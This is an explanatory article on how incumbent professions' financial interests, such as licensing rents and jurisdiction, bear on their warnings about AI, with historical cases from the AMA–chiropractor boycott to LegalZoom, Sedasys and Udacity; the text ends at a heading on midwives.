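# Commercial interests of incumbent professions in public claims about AI harm

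## What do professions stand to lose from AI, and why does it matter for their warnings?

Doctors, nurses, therapists, lawyers and teachers are among the main public sources of warnings about AI in their fields. They warn that chatbots miss dangerous symptoms, invent court cases or do pupils' thinking for them. They also earn their living from work that AI can increasingly do, and the law often reserves part of that work for them. This gives them a conflict of interest, because their own gain could sway a judgment that others trust them to make.

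The people best placed to notice AI failing are often people who lose money if it succeeds. A pharmacist can spot a wrong answer about mixing two drugs that a patient would usually miss. Professionals' financial interest is a reason to check their warnings, but it does not refute them. The same goes for the claims of investors and companies that call the warnings self-serving, since they stand to make money if AI succeeds.

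### Licences and who may do what

A profession is an occupation whose members apply specialised knowledge to other people's problems, usually after long training and under a code of conduct. Medicine is the standard example. An incumbent profession already has recognised control over a kind of work, often protected by law.

The usual legal protection is occupational licensing, which allows only people with a government-recognised credential to do certain work. In most of the United States, for example, a lawyer must pass a bar examination before representing clients. Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025), in *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, distinguish licensing from the milder rules of certification, which protects a job title but lets anyone do the work, and registration, which is compulsory but requires no qualifications. About 20% of American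 workers hold an active licence, twice the share who belong to a union.

Each licensed occupation has a scope of practice, the list of tasks the law allows it to perform. Some American states let nurse practitioners prescribe drugs on their own authority, while others require a doctor's involvement. Doing reserved work without the licence is unauthorised practice. Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, gives an example in Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025). Tennessee used to license alarm installers, and the state board pursued somebody for installing a neighbour's shop-bought security camera.

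Contracts are the more important case. An unlicensed person who drafts contracts for others can expect a cease-and-desist letter from the bar. ChatGPT will draft a contract for anyone who asks, and Allensworth points out that it is hard to know whether the bar should then pursue the person who typed the request or OpenAI.

### How professions hold territory

The sociologist Andrew Abbott argued in 1988 that nobody can understand a profession by studying it alone, because professions compete with one another for jurisdiction, an occupation's accepted claim to control a kind of work. *Generative machine learning in professional work and professional service firms* (Faulconbridge, Elmholdt and colleagues, 2026) ties Abbott's idea to the expertise needed for diagnosis, inference and treatment. When a tenant brings a lawyer a letter from the landlord, for example, the lawyer diagnoses the problem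 (an invalid eviction notice, say), infers from the facts and the statute what a court would probably do, and then acts, with a reply or a lawsuit. Abbott put great weight on inference. A task that needs little of it is routine, and a competitor can more easily take it over.

That helps explain why generative AI alarms professions more than earlier office software did. Older tools found clauses in a stack of contracts or suspicious entries in a ledger. According to Faulconbridge and colleagues, generative AI appears able to take on interpreting and advising, and it is easy enough to use that other occupations and lay people can produce legal advice with it.

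Professions defend their jurisdiction partly through boundary work, a term the sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced in 1983. Here it means public argument that separates legitimate experts or knowledge from outsiders, often to protect authority or resources. One of Gieryn's cases was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who presented science as practical and grounded in observation when arguing against the clergy, but as theoretical and pursued for its own sake when arguing against engineers and mechanics. Both descriptions had some truth, and Tyndall chose the one that suited the rival. A doctor who stresses scientific evidence against a herbalist and human judgment against a chatbot does much the same, and may be right in both cases.

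In 1977, Magali Sarfatti Larson described professionalisation as a market project in which an occupation standardises its training, persuades the state and the public that only the trained are competent, and so turns scarce knowledge into income and social standing. On this account, even when the training is genuine, the occupation still has to keep everyone else out, so a tool that gives outsiders the knowledge threatens the basis of the project.

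### Two economic theories of licensing

Economists have two explanations of why licensing exists, and people who argue about AI tend to lean on one of them without saying so.

In 1963, Kenneth Arrow gave the classic account of licensing as public protection, writing about medicine. Patients cannot test a treatment before buying it, serious illness is too rare for them to learn from experience, and the doctor knows far more than they do. They therefore buy on trust, and entry requirements reduce their uncertainty. Arrow granted that restricting entry raises the cost of care and benefits doctors already in practice, but he thought the public's demand for assured quality explained the restrictions better than doctors' desire for monopoly income. He also acknowledged a weakness that matters now, which is that a licence guarantees that someone once trained but not that they still perform well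 as technology changes.

Without any such assurance, careless advisers can drive careful ones out of the market. Suppose half of all advisers are careful and half careless. Careful advice is worth $100 to a client and costs $80 to give, while careless advice is worth $40 and costs $30. Clients who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $70. At that price the careful advisers lose money and leave, so only the careless ones remain. The economist George Akerlof described this mechanism in 1970, using the example of used cars. Hayne Leland extended it to markets for quality generally in 1979 and showed that a minimum standard makes people better off in a number of cases. He added that a profession which sets its own standard will probably set it too high. Roughly, this is because members collect the higher fee, while most of the harm from a strict standard falls on clients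 who can no longer afford an adviser.

George Stigler gave the opposing account in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), arguing that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and runs mainly for its benefit. A licence keeps competitors out because practising without one is a crime. It also serves incumbents better than a cash subsidy, which would attract newcomers to share the money. Sellers usually win the political contest because each gains a lot, while each customer loses too little to make fighting worthwhile.

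Suppose the number of simple wills people in a town want each month is 500 minus the price in dollars, and any competent drafter, lawyer or not, gives up $100 of other earnings to write one. With open competition, the price settles at $100 and people buy 400 wills. If the law then reserves wills for lawyers, who can write only 200 a month between them, the price rises to $300, where only 200 buyers are left. Lawyers collect $200 above their cost on each will, or $40,000 a month. This is economic rent, meaning income above what a worker would earn if rivals were free to compete. Buyers lose more than lawyers gain, because they pay the extra $40,000 and another 200 people go without wills that they valued at up to $200 more than the cost, a further loss of $20,000.

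So far this example fits Stigler's account, but suppose some of the non-lawyers' wills are defective in ways the buyer can't see. The restriction costs the town $20,000 a month overall and removes 200 non-lawyer wills, so it pays for itself if the hidden damage averages more than $100 a will. The average would be $100 if one will in twenty failed, at a loss of $2,000 each. The lawyers collect the same $40,000 in rent whether their warning about shoddy wills is true or false, so we can't judge the warning by the size of the rent.

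A mistaken warning costs the public more when the AI is cheaper. If a chatbot can draft a will for $5, the lawyers still have the same $40,000 to protect, but excluding the chatbot costs buyers about $102,500 a month instead of $60,000, before accounting for any bad wills.

Stigler tested his own theory on the dates when American states first licensed various occupations and called the results "not robust"; more than half of the regression coefficients were statistically insignificant. Carollo and colleagues had far better data, covering more than 250 occupations from 1870 to 2020, and found support for both his theory and the protective theory. As the protective theory predicts, states more often licensed work in which a mistake does serious harm to a customer, and tended to regulate it earlier. They also licensed in response to competition. The researchers used the places where earlier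 European migrants had settled, and the trades migrants followed, to predict which occupations in which states would face an influx of newcomers. Those occupations became more likely to be regulated.

In nine large occupations, the chance that a state regulated the work also rose by more than 20 percentage points within five years of the founding of a state professional association. Licensing, which is stricter than certification or registration, eventually replaced more than half of those laws, and legislatures seldom repealed it. Carollo and colleagues conclude that for many occupations both motives, protecting the public and limiting competition, are plausible at once. If that holds for AI, a profession's campaign for restrictions will often involve both a real hazard and an attempt to keep out a rival, and you can infer little about one from finding the other.

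### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) gave this mixture its best-known name. While reviewing proposed federal regulations in the 1970s, Yandle found to his surprise that some companies feared losing costly rules. He illustrates this with the law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for it because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support it because it closes their competitors for a day. Officials are content because the law is easy to administer.

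Bootleggers and Baptists need not conspire or even like each other. The Baptists supply a public reason that a politician can repeat, and organised commercial groups supply political resources. Yandle wrote that industry and labour want regulators to protect them from competition, technological change, and losses that threaten profits and jobs. An incumbent profession facing AI could want the same protection. Years later, Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* called the theory "perhaps novel but crude", which seems fair. The theory explains why a rule finds support, but not whether the rule is good. Both groups can support a ban on Sunday alcohol sales whether or not Sunday drinking does harm.

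The metaphor also fits professions less well, because one person can play both parts. A therapist may sincerely fear that a chatbot will mishandle a suicidal teenager and also worry about having fewer bookings next year. Asking the therapist which motive is the real one is unlikely to reveal much.

### Whose interest, exactly

Professions have at least five different things at stake, and these don't always create the same incentives, so saying only that "doctors have an interest in this" is too coarse to be useful.

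Most obviously, professions stand to lose income. Faulconbridge and colleagues cite estimates from 2023 that software could automate about 40% of the working time in professional services such as law, and models have improved a great deal since. Whether a professional gains or loses from that depends on how they charge. If AI cuts the work on a contract from four hours to one, a lawyer who bills $300 an hour earns $300 instead of $1,200. A lawyer who charges a flat $1,200 keeps the whole fee and saves three hours, at least until competitors lower their prices. The hourly lawyer has reason to dislike the tool, while the flat-fee lawyer has reason to buy it and to hope that clients never get it directly.

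Professions also have a newer interest in being paid to review AI output. A human-review requirement is a rule that a person, often a licensed one, must check or approve what an AI system produces. Such a rule may catch serious errors, and it also guarantees paid work for the reviewers and lets a profession accept the technology while keeping its place between the machine and the public. Its appeal to the profession depends on the terms. The writer Cory Doctorow, in Pluralistic's *AI is how bosses wage war on "professions"* (January 2026), imagines a psychotherapist who watches twenty chatbot conversations at once and steps in if one turns dangerous. This arrangement employs one therapist where there might have been several, and that therapist cannot properly help anybody.

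In the same example, Doctorow calls the supervising therapist an "accountability sink", a person whose job is to absorb the blame when the AI harms a patient. Professionals in that position have a selfish reason to warn about AI errors, apart from keeping out competitors, because they expect to be held liable for them. This motive can lead them to exaggerate, but it can also lead them to watch closely how the system fails.

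Professionals also stand to lose status, which is harder to measure in money. Faulconbridge and colleagues note that professionals build their identities around mastering difficult tasks, often through years of apprenticeship, and that generative AI can imitate some of those tasks. They also cite studies of writing work in which AI helped weaker workers more than stronger ones, narrowing the gap between them. A narrower gap is good for novices but could lower the standing of experts who depend on it. Novices are also exposed, though, because AI is being used first for junior tasks.

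Professionals also have working conditions at stake, including pace, staffing, and how much say they have over the tools. Pluralistic describes law firms where senior partners require juniors and paralegals to turn out briefs at inhuman speed and end up with briefs full of invented citations. Partners and juniors belong to the same profession but have nearly opposite incentives. Partners own a share of the profits, so they gain financially from faster drafting, while juniors face the pressure and quite possibly the blame. A partner's warning that the public must not rely on chatbots for legal advice protects the firm's market. A junior's warning that the firm is using them recklessly goes against the employer and could have consequences for the junior, though an outsider might see both simply as lawyers warning about AI.

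The interests of owners and employees differ in similar ways in other professions. A doctor who owns a clinic may welcome software that writes notes but oppose an app that lets patients skip the visit. A salaried nurse may fear that the hospital will use the same note-writing software to justify having fewer nurses on a ward. Most teachers sell nothing to their pupils' families, so their interests lie in their jobs, workload and control of the classroom. Stigler also observed that people gain more from controlling entry to an occupation the longer they stay in it, so a 35-year-old dentist has more to gain from such control than one about to retire.

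A professional association has to speak for all of these people at once, and its statement may reflect whichever group runs it.

### The quarrel over AI

One blunt accusation of protectionism comes from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies. Writing as pmarca in *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment*, he claimed that "AI is simply already illegal across most of the economy". He cited a chart of inflation-adjusted prices in about a dozen sectors. Prices had fallen where technology can enter freely but risen sharply in education, health care and housing, which he blamed on cartels, captured regulators, occupational licensing and other barriers. Fortune (2023), reporting on the post that March, traced the argument to a 2017 talk in which he divided the economy into fast and slow sectors. He was more specific in *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism* (Conversations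 with Tyler, January 2024), where he said that some combination of "doctor licensing, teacher unions, and so forth" could in effect outlaw AI health care and education.

The chart does not establish that licensing made health care, education and housing expensive, because they differ from televisions in many other ways, including public subsidy, scarce land and the amount of human time they use. The economist William Baumol argued in the 1960s that services which depend on human time grow relatively more expensive even without a cartel, because their wages must keep pace with wages in industries where machines have raised output. "Illegal" was also an overstatement. Anyone can ask a chatbot for a contract, as Allensworth says in Marketplace, and the bar has no obvious defendant. The law may well determine whether a company can sell an AI lawyer under that name, or whether an insurer will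 pay for an AI doctor, but it has not stopped people from asking chatbots for legal or medical help.

Allensworth makes a narrower and stronger case. She separates two worries that professions usually voice together: that a client will get bad advice from a bot, and that cheap, decent advice will reduce lawyers' earnings. She thinks licensing boards are poorly placed to tell these apart because most of their members are practitioners, who know their craft thoroughly but know much less about how their rules affect everyone else. She watched Tennessee's alarm board tell a programmer that he needed an alarm installer's licence for his software, which recognised faces so that schools and hospitals could keep out known sex offenders. He said the months it would have taken to get the licence let competitors catch up and effectively ended the business. Allensworth wants the boards to change, and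 she wants AI to reach people who can't afford a lawyer, provided somebody finds a responsible way to do it. She is a licensed lawyer, so at least on lawyers' fees she is arguing against her own profession's interests.

Doctorow defends the professions in his Pluralistic essay. He defines a professional as someone bound by a code of conduct that overrides the orders of an employer and even of the state. A doctor must refuse an administrator's order to harm a patient, for example, and a professional body can expel members for misconduct. Doctorow argues that employers like the idea of replacing professionals with chatbots precisely because chatbots do as they are told. He accepts professionals choosing to use AI as an aid but objects to employers using it to get rid of people entitled to refuse orders.

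Part of this argument holds even if chatbots can do these jobs, which Doctorow flatly denies. Suppose an AI system gave advice as good as a hospital doctor's in every ordinary case. Patients would still lose something if the hospital could quietly instruct it to recommend cheaper treatment and no one there had a duty to object. Someone might build a system that refuses such instructions, but the hospital would choose which system to buy and could pick one that follows them.

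The difficulty for the defence is that a duty to refuse protects people only if the professional is hard to replace. If a hospital could replace a doctor who refuses with an unlicensed person who will comply, the oath would protect nobody. The law makes doctors hard to replace, which lets them refuse but also pushes up their fees. Doctorow comes close to conceding that the power to refuse depends on scarcity when he discusses programmers, who have no licence or disciplinary college. He writes that their scarcity once let them tell their bosses that a plan was stupid, but now that supply has caught up with demand, employers look forward to firing them.

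In a June 2023 essay for his investment firm, a16z, Andreessen used Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers to attack people who campaign for AI regulation, and said that anyone paid to foster panic about AI is probably a bootlegger. But a few lines later he wrote that identifying the actors and impugning their motives is not enough, and that both groups' arguments deserve consideration "on their merits". He was not writing about professions, but the same rule applies to a medical association's warnings about AI, and to the arguments of venture capitalists who, like Andreessen, invest in AI companies.

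## How did professions respond to earlier rivals and machines?

Professions warned the public about cheaper rivals long before AI. Some of those disputes reached court, where opposing lawyers could obtain internal memos and question the people who wrote them. As a result, we know more about what those professions wanted than we usually do in disputes about AI.

### Doctors and chiropractors

Chiropractors treat patients mainly by manipulating the spine. D. D. Palmer founded the occupation in 1895, and early chiropractors taught that disease had a single cause, which they could treat through the spine. The American Medical Association (AMA), the main association of American doctors, regarded this as quackery. It warned of a real danger, since someone with cancer or diabetes who saw a chiropractor instead of a doctor might die.

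In 1963 the AMA created a Committee on Quackery, whose main goal was to contain and eliminate chiropractic. The AMA's code of ethics already forbade doctors to associate professionally with unscientific practitioners. In 1966 the AMA labelled chiropractic an "unscientific cult", and the next year its Judicial Council ruled that any professional association with chiropractors was unethical. Doctors could not refer patients to them, accept patients from them, read X-rays for them, teach them or share a practice with them. The AMA sent the Council's opinion to 56 specialty boards and associations.

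In *Wilk v. American Medical Ass'n*, the federal trial judge described this history and its commercial side (Getzendanner, 1987). Doctors and chiropractors competed for the same patients, mostly people with back pain. In 1964 Joseph Sabatier, a member of the AMA committee, wanted to convey that chiropractors were taking young doctors' money. In a confidential 1971 report, the committee told the AMA's trustees that it had persuaded other health groups to adopt the policy partly to "minimize the chiropractic argument that the campaign is simply one of economics".

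Chester Wilk and other chiropractors sued the AMA in 1976 under the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain competition. A jury found for the AMA, but an appeal court ordered a new trial and allowed the AMA to raise a "patient care defense". To use it, the AMA had to show that it was genuinely concerned about scientific method in treating patients, that this concern was objectively reasonable, that it was the dominant motive for the boycott, and that nothing less restrictive of competition would have been adequate.

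The AMA won on both questions about motive. Getzendanner had some doubts about its sincerity but noted that it was attacking other unscientific treatments at the time, including a supposed cancer cure called Krebiozen. She found too many references to chiropractors as competitors to ignore, but still concluded that patient care was the dominant motive.

The AMA lost on the other two points. Its committee had plenty of material suggesting that chiropractic was unscientific and harmful, but it never followed up evidence that chiropractors did better than doctors with some problems, such as workers' back injuries. By the time of the trial, the AMA's own witnesses agreed that some manipulation had a scientific basis, and Getzendanner thought chiropractic had probably improved during the boycott. The concern was therefore not reasonable for the entire boycott, which lasted until 1980. The AMA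 also offered no evidence that it had tried a milder remedy, educating the public, and failed. By the mid-1970s every state licensed chiropractors, and Getzendanner thought it would be hard to persuade any court that a conspiracy to eliminate a licensed profession was the only way to protect patients.

The trial judge ordered an injunction against the AMA, and Manion (1990) upheld it for the appeal court in *Wilk v. American Medical Association*. Both judges declined to say whether chiropractic worked. The trial heard evidence of some alarming practices, such as adjusting the skull to cure cerebral palsy, and a study showing that the chiropractors who sued had no shared method for treating common symptoms. But nobody had run the controlled study that could have settled the question, although the AMA's delegates had called for one in 1980.

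The AMA's concern was sincere and partly right, and it mattered more to the AMA than money. But the AMA broke the law when it acted on that concern by organising a boycott, without checking the contrary evidence or trying anything milder. It could legally have kept criticising chiropractic in public and lobbying against it. As Manion explained, antitrust law protects groups that petition the government, even for limits on competition, so the trial judge had left the AMA's lobbying and public information work out of her decision.

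### Engineers and competitive bids

The National Society of Professional Engineers had 69,000 members in the 1970s, about 12,000 of them consultants. From 1964 its code of ethics forbade engineers to give a client any figure, whether in dollars, days of work or a percentage of building costs, that would let the client compare prices before choosing an engineer. The client was supposed to choose by reputation and then negotiate a fee, moving on to another engineer if they couldn't agree. If a client insisted on seeing prices first, the engineer had to withdraw.

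The society defended the ban as a safety rule. It argued that an engineer who won a job with a low bid would be tempted to skimp on the extensive testing and calculation needed to find the most economical design. The client would then pay more for the building than the low fee had saved, and the building might endanger the public. Lee Loevinger, the society's lawyer, told the U.S. Supreme Court that his client was "opposing the Government and advocating the public interest". Engineers also had a plain financial interest in the ban, because their fees came to well over $2 billion a year and it stopped clients from comparing prices.

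In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the society's ban on competitive bidding without deciding whether low bids lead to bad buildings. It reasoned that the ban could protect quality only by keeping fees high enough to remove the temptation to do inferior work, so the society's defence confirmed the charge that the ban restrained price competition. The Court added that Congress had already chosen competition when it passed the Sherman Act, and that a profession that thought its work too dangerous for competition should ask Congress for an exemption.

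Two footnotes in the opinion give conflicting evidence on whether the warning was true. Until 1968 the society let its members bid for work in foreign countries where local law or practice required it, which weakens the safety argument, since bad engineering is dangerous abroad too. But Congress had passed the Brooks Act, which made federal agencies choose engineers in much the way the society recommended. Evidently some buyers with no stake in engineers' fees thought it sensible to put reputation before price. The Court answered that a buyer may make this choice for itself, but sellers may not agree to impose it on every buyer.

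Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the result but preferred a narrower reason. Even if quality counted in the ban's favour, he wrote, the ban was far too broad, because it also applied when a client had given several engineers full details of the job. That seems the better argument, since it addresses the safety claim directly. The engineers never got the hearing on the facts that the AMA later received.

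The judgment was less restrictive than the society had feared. The engineer Quinn (1980) pointed out to colleagues in *The United States Supreme Court Decision* that the judgment did not require anyone to bid. Engineers who believed price competition was dangerous could still refuse to take part, as long as they didn't agree with one another to refuse.

### Lawyers and software

In Texas, only members of the State Bar could practise law, which included preparing a will or a contract if that took legal skill. A committee appointed by the Texas Supreme Court enforced the rule. In the late 1990s it sued Parsons Technology, the publisher of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that drafted wills, leases and other documents from users' answers to its questions. The committee called this unauthorised practice and said it wanted to protect the public from shoddy legal advice. In January 1999 federal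 judge Barefoot Sanders ruled for the committee, and his court banned the program's sale in Texas.

According to Government Technology's *Lassoing Legal Software*, the committee would not say who had complained about the program or produce anyone who claimed it had hurt them. Some Texas lawyers concluded that a small group of colleagues was protecting its turf. Mark Ticer, who headed the committee's Dallas branch, denied any economic motive and said the committee was following precedent. He had a point about precedent, because a Texas appeal court had ruled against a self-help book on wills in 1992. Ticer also said the dispute was "about money", meaning the millions of dollars that Parsons earned in Texas.

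The legislature took up the question within months. The House Research Organization's *Exemptions for legal self-help materials from law practice definition* (1999), an analysis for Texas lawmakers, records the arguments on both sides. Supporters of legalising such products said there were no documented consumer complaints about them, whereas complaints against lawyers were common. The lack of complaints is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a faulty will usually comes to light only after its maker has died. Opponents warned that forms written for the whole country might miss peculiarities of Texas law. They also said that a client could sue an incompetent lawyer or complain to the State Bar, while someone with a bad program had no such remedy.

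The profession offered little opposition to the bill. No witness spoke against it in committee, the State Bar's witness took neither side, and all six members present voted for it. The original text required only a notice that no Texas lawyer had prepared the product, which some critics thought too weak. The version that passed, as quoted in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit's *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology Inc* (1999), required publishers to state "clearly and conspicuously" that the product was no substitute for a lawyer's advice. The appeal court lifted the ban that June because the law had changed, so it never had to decide whether the program was any good.

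LegalZoom later sold much the same service on the internet. In Missouri, customers brought a class action against it over its fees. According to Laughrey (2011), in *Janson v. LegalZoom.com, Inc*, customers answered an online questionnaire that skipped irrelevant questions, and software put their answers into a template written by lawyers from outside Missouri. The will questionnaire asked whether to protect the customer's personal representative from liability and said that most people answered yes, which could count as either information or advice.

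The customers did not claim that anything was wrong with their documents. One of them, Todd Janson, had paid $121.95 for a will, and Missouri law let people recover three times what they had paid to an unlicensed practitioner. Laughrey let most of the case go forward. Fortune (2011) had expected her ruling to be only the second anywhere on whether such software was legal, after the one in Texas. The two sides then agreed to settle just before trial. The ABA Journal's *LegalZoom Can Continue to Offer Documents in Missouri Under Proposed Settlement* reported that the company would compensate customers and stay in business under the proposed terms.

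The dispute in North Carolina took longer. According to the Carolina Journal, the State Bar sent LegalZoom a cease-and-desist letter in 2008 but never sought an injunction. Two years later, the Bar cited that letter when it refused to register the company's prepaid legal plans. LegalZoom sued in 2011 and added a federal claim for $10.5 million in 2015. That claim relied on a new Supreme Court ruling against a state dental board, according to the ABA Journal's *LegalZoom resolves $10.5M antitrust suit against North Carolina State Bar*.

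They settled that October. *LegalZoom.com, Inc. v. N.C. State Bar* (2015), in the North Carolina Business Court, allowed the company to keep selling documents if it let customers see a document before paying, told them it was no substitute for a lawyer, and accepted full liability for its products. A lawyer licensed in North Carolina also had to review every blank template. This human review costs little because the lawyer checks each template once rather than every customer's will. The liability condition addressed the Texas opponents' complaint that people harmed by software had no recourse.

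In *NC State Bar-LegalZoom Settlement Sets Stage For Legislative Action*, Rawlings (2016) presented the settlement to the state's lawyers as giving the State Bar the consumer protections it had been seeking. If those protections were really what the State Bar wanted, it could probably have had them years earlier. The State Bar and LegalZoom had both promised to support the North Carolina General Assembly's *Unauthorized Practice of Law Changes* (2015), which became law in June 2016.

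### Anaesthetists and Sedasys

Sedasys was a Johnson & Johnson machine that gave patients the sedative propofol during colonoscopies and similar examinations. It monitored oxygen, breathing, heart rhythm and blood pressure, and prompted the patient through an earpiece to squeeze a handset. If the patient did not respond, or oxygen fell, the machine reduced or stopped the drug.

The American Society of Anesthesiologists, which represents doctors who specialise in anaesthesia, opposed the machine on safety grounds. A dose of propofol that makes one patient drowsy can stop another from breathing. No drug reverses propofol's effects, and a machine that can turn off the drip still can't open a blocked airway.

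Anaesthetists also had a growing business to protect. In a *JAMA* study of insurance claims, Liu and colleagues (2012) found that the share of these examinations with an anaesthesia provider present roughly doubled between 2003 and 2009, to about 30%. Most of the patients were at low risk, and the researchers estimated that the United States was spending about $1.1 billion a year on anaesthesia services for them. *The Washington Post* reported in 2015 that Sedasys cost $150 to $200 a procedure, while an anaesthetist could cost $2,000.

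The main trial, by Pambianco and colleagues (2011), randomly assigned 1,000 patients to Sedasys or to the usual sedation, an older combination of drugs given by the examining doctor's own team without an anaesthetist. Patients on Sedasys had fewer and milder drops in oxygen. The trial was good evidence that Sedasys was safer than the usual sedation, but not that it was as safe as an anaesthetist giving propofol, the work it threatened to replace.

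Advisers to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices in the United States, voted 8 to 2 for Sedasys in 2009. The FDA rejected it in 2010, then approved it in 2013 after the company appealed. The approval covered only healthy adults having routine examinations under light to moderate sedation, and required an anaesthesia professional to be immediately available. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling the machine in March 2016, blaming poor sales, while it was cutting back its medical device business.

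Anaesthetists probably contributed to the machine's failure. The long review delayed the launch, and a hospital that must keep an anaesthetist nearby saves less money by buying a machine. Anaesthesia departments also have a large say in how hospitals sedate patients, so the company often needed cooperation from the anaesthetists it was competing with.

But Sedasys would have had commercial problems anyway. Many patients and doctors preferred deeper sedation than it could provide. The savings also went to insurers rather than clinics. Suppose an insurer pays an anaesthetist $600 separately from the clinic's own fixed fee. If the clinic switches to a machine that costs it $150 to use, the insurer saves $600 and the clinic loses $150. Some clinics employed anaesthetists and kept part of their fees, so they stood to lose even more. Weak sales ended Sedasys, and the conditions on its approval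 were one of several causes of those weak sales. Nobody showed that the machine had harmed patients, but too few patients were sedated with it to rule out rare accidents.

### Teachers, teaching machines and online courses

The psychologist B. F. Skinner built teaching machines in the 1950s. A pupil read a short question in a window, wrote an answer, and moved a lever to reveal the right one. Each step was small enough that the pupil was nearly always correct, and Skinner thought the immediate confirmation made the learning last. He estimated in 1954 that a child needed about 25,000 confirmations to become good at basic arithmetic, and that a teacher with a full class could supply only a few thousand.

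Critics worried that teaching machines would drill children in small facts and leave out discussion and judgment. Teachers also had jobs at stake. Skinner insisted in *Teaching Machines* (1958) that he did not want to replace them, but he also wrote that a teacher "may teach more students than heretofore". A school board could easily take that to mean it needed fewer teachers.

Even so, the organised profession did not try to ban the machines. In 1960 a department of the National Education Association, the largest American teachers' organisation, published a source book on them, edited by A. A. Lumsdaine and Robert Glaser. In Wilbur Schramm's 1964 review of the early research, about half of the studies comparing programmed lessons with ordinary teaching found no clear difference, and nearly all of the rest favoured the programmes.

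Teaching machines faded for other reasons. Audrey Watters's history *Teaching Machines* (2021) describes Skinner's years of frustration with manufacturers who delayed or dropped his designs. Publishers also found that they could print the same sequence of questions in a cheap book. Teachers could make a classroom device fail by not using it. Larry Cuban argued in *Teachers and Machines* (1986) that this happened to film, radio and television in schools because they did not suit the way teachers had to run a class.

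The argument became much more open at San José State University, a public university in California. In 2013 administrators encouraged the philosophy department to use online lectures by Michael Sandel, a Harvard professor, distributed by the non-profit company edX. The department refused and published an open letter to Sandel that spring. The philosophers wrote that students learn by arguing with a scholar who is in the room. They feared that rich universities would keep their professors while poorer ones showed videos. They also openly acknowledged their own interest, warning that such courses would "replace professors, dismantle departments" and leave public university students with a worse education. Sandel replied that online courses were no substitute for personal teaching and that the worry about public universities was legitimate.

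Meanwhile the university was running a pilot with Udacity, a private company, to offer three introductory maths and statistics courses online for credit at $150 each. The table compares the share of students who passed in the first term with the usual pass rate on campus, using figures that Udacity published that August.

| Course | Online, spring 2013 | On campus |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary statistics | 50.5% | 76.3% |
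| College algebra | 25.4% | 64.7% |
| Remedial maths | 23.8% | 45.5% |

These figures gave the critics some support, though the comparison was unfair to Udacity. Its students included teenagers from a high school in a poor part of Oakland, some of whom had trouble getting to a computer, and university students who had already failed remedial maths. The university paused the project in July. Results from a summer term were much better, with 83% passing statistics, but about half of the summer students already had a degree, so this comparison unfairly favoured Udacity.

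Another trial at the same university complicates the philosophers' case. In autumn 2012 an engineering class watched edX lectures at home and worked on problems with its own instructor in the classroom. About nine in ten students passed, compared with fewer than six in ten in the ordinary version of the course. The classes were not randomly assigned, but the result suggests that recorded lectures can work well when a teacher is still there. Pass rates have no bearing, however, on the philosophers' greatest fear, that administrators would use the lectures to cut staff.

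Udacity's founder, Sebastian Thrun, gave the critics their best evidence. Although he had a commercial interest in defending his product, he told the magazine *Fast Company* that November, "We have a lousy product," and turned the company towards job training.

### Patterns across the disputes

As far as the records show, none of these professions had good figures comparing its results with its rival's when it first objected. They argued from expertise and from plausible accounts of what could go wrong. The rivals' evidence was little better. Legal publishers relied on an absence of complaints, and Johnson & Johnson's tests did not compare its machine with an anaesthetist.

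Where lawmakers or the parties to a lawsuit compromised, they usually kept part of the warning and dropped the ban. Texas required a label, and North Carolina required a label, a lawyer's review and full liability. Each was a less restrictive alternative, a remedy that would prevent the same harm while excluding fewer competitors. The AMA lost in court largely because it hadn't tried one. The conditions on Sedasys were also milder than a ban, but they kept members of the incumbent profession close at hand for every procedure, which made the machine much less worth buying.

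The professions differed most in their power to exclude a rival. Doctors and engineers used private codes of ethics, which exposed them to antitrust law. The Texas lawyers relied on a statute and lost its protection when the legislature changed its position. Anaesthetists had to persuade a federal agency. Teachers could only decline to use the machines they were offered and complain in public, and they caused the least difficulty for anyone who wanted to test one.

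Who won a dispute also doesn't show whether the warning was true. The AMA lost a case even though the judge accepted that some chiropractors were doing alarming things. The anaesthetists' rival disappeared without anyone learning whether it was more dangerous than they were. San José State was the only case where outcome figures arrived within months of the warning, and they came from a different company's courses in a different subject. Researchers have much better figures on nurses and midwives, whose independence doctors also opposed.

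## Did earlier safety warnings turn out to be right?

Economists have tested some warnings from doctors by tracking how patients fared when the rules on who could treat them changed. The results are mixed. Doctors were right to warn about untrained midwives and largely right about nurses treating the hardest emergency cases, but researchers have not detected harm from letting nurses do children's check-ups with less supervision.

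### How to test a warning

Sicker people tend to go to whoever has more training, so comparing the two groups' patients doesn't on its own show which group provides safer care. A nurse who mostly treats sprains will lose fewer patients than a doctor who mostly treats heart attacks, however skilled either of them is.

Researchers therefore look for a rule change and compare how outcomes changed there with how they changed in places that kept the old rule. Suppose a state lets nurses run clinics without a doctor, and avoidable hospital admissions there fall from 50 to 46 per 1,000 patients. In neighbouring states they fall from 60 to 53. Admissions fell by 4 in the first state and by 7 in its neighbours, so the new rule appears to have caused 3 extra admissions per 1,000, even though the state's rate fell and is still the lowest. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect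 of permanent differences between states, such as younger patients, and of changes that happened everywhere, such as better drugs.

A comparison between states that changed a rule and states that didn't can't remove the effect of something else that changed in one state at the same time, such as a new hospital. It assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the rule change, which nobody can observe. Researchers can check whether the groups moved in parallel beforehand, and they can look at outcomes the rule could not have affected. For example, if a law about nurses seems to reduce deaths from lightning, something other than the law explains the difference.

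A study can also miss a real harm. Sometimes the law changes but hospitals carry on as before, so outcomes stay the same whether or not the warning was true. In other cases, the law affects too few people for the harm to show up. If it moves 5% of patients from doctors to nurses, and those patients become 20% more likely to end up in hospital, the state's overall rate rises by only 1%, which few studies could distinguish from chance.

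### Midwives

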